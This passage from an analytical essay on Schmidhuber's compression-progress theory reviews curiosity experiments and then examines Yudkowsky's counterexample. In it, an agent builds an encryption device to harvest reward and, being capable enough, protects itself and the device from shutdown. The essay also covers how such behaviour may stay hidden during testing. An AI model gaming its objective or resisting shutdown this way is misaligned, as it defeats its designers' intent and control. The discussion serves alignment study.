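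These comparisons are better evidence for the 1991 argument than the 1991 experiment was, because agents with the two kinds of reward faced the same noise and used the same predictive models. They support part of the 2009 claim, that a curious agent should seek progress instead of surprise. But the shortcut gives a biased reward when events depend on earlier events, as they do for Schmidhuber's observer.

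### Whether past progress predicts future progress

An agent knows its compression progress only after learning, but it has to decide beforehand what to study. In a 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore propose that data is interesting if the observer can *expect* further progress on it, whereas in the talk's theory it is interesting while the observer is making progress. They also ask whether past progress helps to predict further progress.

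Herrmann and Schmidhuber imagine searching for shorter and shorter programs that output a given string, while allowing the programs more and more running time. The length of the shortest program found so far stays level for a while and then drops, and each drop is a discovery. The chance of another drop depends on what kinds of strings the world contains. They consider strings typed at random, strings produced by randomly typed programs, and strings produced by programs with a penalty for long running times.

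For the first two kinds, the chance of another discovery falls exponentially with the time since the last one, measured by the complexity in bits of the models the search has covered. Each further bit without a discovery roughly halves the chance of another, so after ten bits it is about one in a thousand, ignoring smaller corrections. The size and number of earlier discoveries make little difference. Expected further progress is greater for strings produced by random programs than for strings typed at random, about 95 times as great if the best description is still 20 bits longer than the most complex models covered. With the penalty for running time, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

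These theorems involve running times that no physical computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, each for at most 100,000 steps. In all three, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less further progress there was on average.

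The result gives some theoretical support to the talk's account of boredom, since an agent does well to leave data on which it has stopped improving. It also suggests a practical rule of favoring the task on which the agent made progress most recently, whereas existing curious agents often favor the task with the largest progress.

However, the outputs of tiny programs are a poor model of science. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect the whole history of progress to matter in subjects such as the weather, where each discovery uncovers new puzzles. Gravity seems to be another. More than two centuries passed between Newton's law and Einstein's theory, and physicists following a rule based only on recent progress might have given up long before Einstein.

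### Agents based on language models

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Schmidhuber also co-authored, argues that current agents based on large language models explore at random and are not curious. Such an agent can try more varied answers or search through more of them, but its weights stay the same while it works. The paper argues that the agent is therefore sampling from a fixed model instead of improving a model of its environment.

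The paper sets four conditions for calling an agent curious. The agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned once the observations are no longer in its input. A fully open-ended agent must also decide for itself what to investigate. The paper reports no experiments but suggests tests. For example, a researcher could offer an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, one more informative than the other. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the researcher switches off the intrinsic reward.

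One objection is that in-context learning is already a form of compression progress, since the predictions improve as observations accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the agents don't choose actions in order to improve their predictions, and that the improvement is lost along with the observations that produced it. The loss is due to limited input length. The claim about how the agents choose actions is harder to establish for a model whose internal workings are obscure, so they write that curiosity in such systems "has not been demonstrated", not that it is absent.

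Not all of the paper's examples support Schmidhuber's theory. WorldLLM, which meets the first four conditions, keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it explores. Its developers tried several intrinsic rewards, and prediction error, the reward from Schmidhuber's first design, worked best. A reward based on learning progress did worse because the progress was hard to estimate.

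Amayuelas and colleagues also discuss systems such as AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by trying variations and keeping those that score higher. Such systems have discovered mathematical algorithms without any reward for compression progress. So whatever motivates human scientists, an agent can make at least some discoveries without the drive Schmidhuber described. But people still chose the problems, and he would expect curiosity to matter most in that part of science.

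### Whether people follow learning progress

Psychologists have tested whether people choose activities by how fast they are learning. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the choices of 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned the answer. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

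After 15 practice turns with each family, the players had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers had told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The others spent 33% on the easiest family and 23% on the random one. People evidently have the noisy-TV problem too, at least when they expect a test.

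The researchers then tried to explain each player's choices by the player's recent success rate with each family and the recent change in that rate, which they used to measure learning progress. A model with both quantities fitted better than a model with only one for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. So learning progress helps explain what people choose, but only partly. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero and varied widely, so many players must have tended to avoid the families where they were improving.

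Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. This fits the theory, but the researchers sorted the players by their behavior and did not assign them to a strategy, so perhaps people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning faster there. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report on 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Researchers have not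 settled how best to define that progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a formula used in this research may be suboptimal, and they call for experiments that can distinguish between the competing definitions.

All these experiments are about what people and programs choose to explore. None of them used art, music or humor, so they don't test the talk's claims about those subjects. They also measured success at guessing, which is only loosely related to the number of bits a brain might save. Ten and colleagues did ask players how interesting they had found each family of monsters, and the ratings rose with the time players had spent on it, but being interested in what a monster eats is very different from finding a joke funny.

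## Yudkowsky's counterexample of encrypted data

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what there was to learn. A more capable agent could build its own source of data, and the best-known objection to the talk is based on that possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, says he raised the objection during the question period.

Yudkowsky described the exchange in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* gives an abridged transcript. By his account, Schmidhuber had announced "the one true utility function" for AI, which was to increase the compression of data from the environment, because both science and art do this. Yudkowsky replied that science does improve compression, but that an agent would score far higher by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros with a cryptographic key and then reveals the key. A long stream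 that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

*Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the same exchange. An unforeseen maximum is the highest-scoring option under a utility function when the function's designer did not think of that option and would not want it. The entry adds that the devices would generate their keys at random internally. The trick depends on this, because an agent that knew the key beforehand could compress the stream from the start.

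Both accounts come from Yudkowsky's side, since he is also the entry's main author, and neither gives Schmidhuber's answer. Khan's comments on the talk for Discover don't mention the exchange. The recording could show what the two men said, but nobody seems to have published the question or the answer from it.

There is better evidence that the argument itself dates from that time. In the 2010 paper with two caveats about the theory, Looks set out a nearly identical objection and credited it to a 2009 personal communication from Steve Rayhawk. Looks also thanked Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for helpful discussion, so Schmidhuber probably knew the argument by then, whoever thought of it first.

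### Counting the bits

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with AES, a standard cipher, using a random 256-bit key. Anyone with the key can recover the zeros, but without it the output looks like a million coin tosses, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to try. The cryptographer David Wagner used a very similar file as an example in a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: Perfect compression and true randomness*, where he argued that perfect compression would require the ability to break every existing cryptosystem. A real observer therefore has to store the stream bit by bit, which takes about a million bits.

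Then the device displays the key. The observer can now replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros under that key. The key is 256 bits and a program for the cipher perhaps 5,000, so the compressed description is about 5,300 bits long. The observer has made about 995,000 bits of compression progress on data that contained nothing worth knowing.

Hardly any other stream of the same length could pay more. When an observer keeps learning about a fixed piece of data, each reward is the new value of B minus the old one, and the intermediate values cancel:

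(B₁ − B₀) + (B₂ − B₁) + … + (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁) = Bₙ − B₀

B is the negative of the number of bits needed to store the data, so its final value can't be above zero. Its first value can't be much below the negative of the raw length, because an observer can always store the data uncompressed. The total reward therefore can't be much more than the raw length, which is a million bits here. Encrypted zeros come close to this limit because they look random at first and later prove trivial to compress.

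Scientific data falls short of the limit because existing knowledge already compresses some of it and noise can't be compressed. If a telescope delivers a million bits, which an astronomer's existing knowledge compresses to 600,000, and 400,000 of those are measurement noise, even a perfect theory could save only another 200,000 bits. The device gets closer to the limit as the stream gets longer. For a billion zeros, the key and the program take up the same number of bits as before, so the agent achieves about 99.9995% of the limit.

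After that, the agent could do better only by receiving data faster or for longer. The utility function in *Driven by Compression Progress* takes into account the agent's remaining lifespan, including the possibility of extending it, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to protect itself and its device from anyone who wanted to switch them off. Yudkowsky makes this point about goals in general in the Stanford talk, saying that an AI has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down whether it wants paperclips or diamonds.

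### Whether the trick pays twice

After the first stream, the agent knows the cipher. Whether it gets any reward for a second stream with a new key depends on how it calculates the reward.

The simple difference compares the bits needed for the stream before and after the key appears. The second stream costs a million bits until then and only 256 afterwards, because the observer already has the program for the cipher. The reward is slightly higher than the first time, and the device can repeat the trick forever. (On the most literal reading of the formula, where memorizing noise already pays, the agent wouldn't even need a key.)

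The procedure in the paper's appendix runs the old and new compressors on the same copy of the history. Once that copy includes the second key, the old compressor can use it too. If the old compressor has learned to try recorded keys on any stretch that looks random, both compressors encode the second stream in about 256 bits. The saving comes from new data rather than a better compressor, so it produces no reward.

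| What the device produces | Reward by the simple difference | Reward when both compressors have the key |
|---|---|---|
| First stream and key | about 995,000 | about 995,000 |
| Second stream, same cipher, new key | about 999,700 | about 0 |
| Third stream, new cipher | about 995,000 | about 995,000 |

Whether the agent earns zero reward for the second stream depends on how general the compressor's learning from the first was. If the compressor had learned only to decrypt the first stream with the first key, it would have to learn again for the second, and the agent would earn the reward again.

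If the compressor has learned the general trick, the agent has to vary the cipher. It could build a device that makes up a new scrambling procedure each time and reveals it at the end. The compressor might eventually handle this too, by learning to run any procedure it finds in its records. The agent would then need another kind of puzzle, too hard to solve at once but easy enough to solve later. An agent that spends its life setting itself such puzzles is less absurd than one that decrypts zeros forever, and its work might resemble that of some pure mathematicians.

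This weaker objection is still enough to rebut the claim that an AI maximizing compression progress would devote itself to science and art. The agent can choose how simple to make a pattern and how well to hide it, whereas a physicist has to work with the data nature provides. The reward doesn't favor puzzles about stars or living things over invented puzzles about nothing. However, the reward is harder to get than the stronger objection assumed, because inventing a good puzzle takes time. For an agent of modest ability, studying the natural world may well yield more reward. Nobody has calculated how capable an agent would have to be before its own puzzles yielded more.

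Looks adds that the counterexample depends on taking computing time into account. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom number generator turns a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent then gets access to the seed. This saves nearly 2ⁿ bits, and n can be arbitrarily large. But if running time is ignored, the agent doesn't need to be given the seed. A short program could try every seed until the output matched the start of the sequence, so about n bits would have been enough even before the agent got access.

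Under the measure that adds the logarithm of the running time, Looks puts the gain from learning the seed at only about log n. Trying all 2ⁿ seeds takes only about n times as long as writing out 2ⁿ bits, and multiplying the time by n adds only log n to the measure. The AES stream is far shorter than 2²⁵⁶ bits, so learning its key would save more, but still only about 250 bits instead of a million, since trying 2²⁵⁶ keys adds only 256 to the logarithm. This defense of the theory is weak because no computer could try that many keys and, as Looks says, Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power.

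### Boredom, external reward and embedded agents

Schmidhuber's most natural reply is that his agent would get bored, because it loses interest in anything it can already compress. This answers the objection for a familiar trick, if the agent compares both compressors on the same history, but not for a new one. Under the newer version of the theory, a revealed key even seems to be a clear example of interesting data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe several possibilities when an agent adds a new object to its compressed history. The object may be random relative to the history, or it may be compressible by itself. Either the object or the history may also make the other easier to describe, which they call "interesting in context". A key is 256 random bits that are useless alone but decrypt a million bits of older data.

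Because interest is defined by expected progress, the agent also has a reason to stay with a device that has kept producing new and solvable puzzles.

A second reply appeals to external reward. *Driven by Compression Progress* says that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve external problems, not just to satisfy their curiosity. A designer could reward useful work, or punish the agent for building the device. But if the agent simply adds the two kinds of reward, a device that yields a million bits a minute may outweigh any ordinary reward for work. The designer could make the external reward large enough to always outweigh the device, but then the external reward would decide what the agent does, and the designer would have to search it for unforeseen maximums. The paper also says that an agent with no known way to get more external reward will essentially maximize interestingness,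 so it might still build the device at such times.

Looks suggests weighting the data instead, so that progress on the contents of books or images of human faces would count but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. Looks admits that this is less elegant, though perhaps more practical. If images of faces count, a device could still hide its stream in tiny variations between pictures of faces. Someone would also have to set the weights by listing what people find worth understanding, and that list would supply much of what a single principle was meant to explain.

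One reader of Yudkowsky's story instead attributed the flaw to the agent being part of the environment that supplies its data, which lets it rig the supply. On this view, the example doesn't refute the idea that understanding the world is valuable in itself. That seems right, though incomplete. Someone can value knowledge without being tempted by the device, and a program that only watched could never build one.

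But Schmidhuber's observer is meant to create data as well as watch. The abstract of his paper defines curiosity as a desire "to create or discover" new regular data, and art enters the theory as a form of creation. A rule against making one's own data would therefore exclude painting as well as the encryption device. The agent also leaves its utility function alone and really does compress its data, so it isn't cheating by adopting a bogus utility function.

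### A moral goal or an explanation of curiosity

According to the Arbital entry, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI. *Driven by Compression Progress* instead presents the principle as an explanation of what people and animals already do, and as a useful drive to build into artificial agents. Its outlook section proposes experiments in psychology and neuroscience, and adds that success would be further motivation to try the principle on robots. The nearest it comes to a recommendation is the remark that every intelligent system with future goals should want to compress its history, "simply to improve its ability to plan ahead", which treats compression as a means to those goals.

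Schmidhuber may have gone further on stage, before an audience that had come to hear about the future of AI. Or Yudkowsky, who spent much of his time thinking about what goals to give an AI, may have mistaken Schmidhuber's description for a proposal. The talk's title fits the second possibility better.

The device is a much weaker objection to the theory as an explanation of human curiosity. Hardly anyone would sit through a million random digits to learn the password at the end, and the theory doesn't predict that they would, because nobody can run AES in their head and so the key doesn't make anyone's memories easier to compress. People do seem to enjoy discovering hidden patterns that they can grasp. They solve cryptograms in newspapers, and they read detective stories in which the last chapter explains odd details in the first. Looks takes the objection to show that people weight compression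 progress by how much the data matters to them, which qualifies the theory without overturning it.

Schmidhuber's later remarks on AI risk also make it unlikely that he favored one moral goal for all AIs. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an interviewer asked him by email how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity. "Low for the next few months", he replied. He thought it highly likely, over the next few decades, that an AI of roughly human level could make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, mostly because some of his own work, including the Gödel machine, seemed "almost there".

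The interviewer also asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly to human values. Schmidhuber answered by quoting one of his papers, in which he wrote that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving machines that accept any utility function, many users will plug in many different goals, often in conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply. The survivors will define in hindsight which values are good, because only survivors promote their values.

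If so, nobody can choose the goal of AI, and there would be little point in proposing the best one. Schmidhuber mentioned creative machines in the interview, but as a route to superhuman intelligence, not as a way to make it safe.

His argument has gaps. He assumes that somebody will publish the recipe, and one reader was shocked that he didn't conclude that nobody should. Another saw a contradiction between expecting an AI to become vastly superhuman within days and expecting many AIs to compete, since the first might take over before it had rivals. His remark about survivors is weaker still, because predicting who will be left to praise the winning values gives people alive now no reason to accept them.

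In a 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber made a prediction that follows more directly from his theory. He expects advanced AIs to be fascinated at first by life and the history of civilization, then to lose interest once they understand them. In the long run, he thinks, their most interesting sources of information will be other AIs. Humanity would bore them like a song played fifty times. This prediction is reassuring only if AIs that have lost interest in people also leave them alone. A reward for compression progress gives AIs no reason to preserve what they have finished learning about.

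### Why designers miss such maximums

Yudkowsky later used the case to teach a general lesson about designing goals. The Arbital entry states it with two measures, the utility function U that a programmer gives an AI and the programmer's own standard of goodness, V. The programmer thinks through some options and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U and is also good by V. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which contains another, π₀, such that

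E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

Building the encryption device (π₀) has a higher expected score on the official goal than doing science and art (π₁), but is far worse by the programmer's own standard. The entry's other example is an AI with the goal of producing smiles. Its programmer expects it to make people happy, but it could get more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces. The compression example is better for teaching because anyone can work out how close the device comes to the maximum score, without first having to accept that an AI could make molecular smiley faces.

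The entry suggests that Schmidhuber overlooked the device because it was weird and he didn't find it attractive. People looking for ways to achieve a goal tend to think of ways they would like. A companion entry, *Missing the weird alternative*, develops this explanation, but first refers readers who aren't yet convinced that such oversights are dangerous to the main argument. That caution is appropriate here, because if Schmidhuber was only explaining curiosity, he had no particular reason to look for the maximum, and there was no oversight to explain.

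Testing may not reveal the problem either. An agent too weak to build the device would explore its surroundings much as Schmidhuber expected, and would seem curious and harmless to its developers. It could build the device only after becoming more capable. Yudkowsky calls this a context disaster, and in the MIRI transcript he compares it to drawing balls from one barrel and then, without warning, from another. Forbidding the device would probably not help for long, because the next best option tends to resemble the forbidden one. If encryption were banned, for example, the agent could still use Rayhawk's pseudorandom generator.

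Arbital lists several partial remedies. Designers could permit only approved kinds of plans, give the AI limited tasks, have it stop short of the extreme maximum, or have it imitate people. They could also let it learn its utility function instead of writing it by hand, although a learned function can have unforeseen maximums too. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky urged researchers to state their ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. Schmidhuber had done so, which is why a listener could work out what would maximize his formula.
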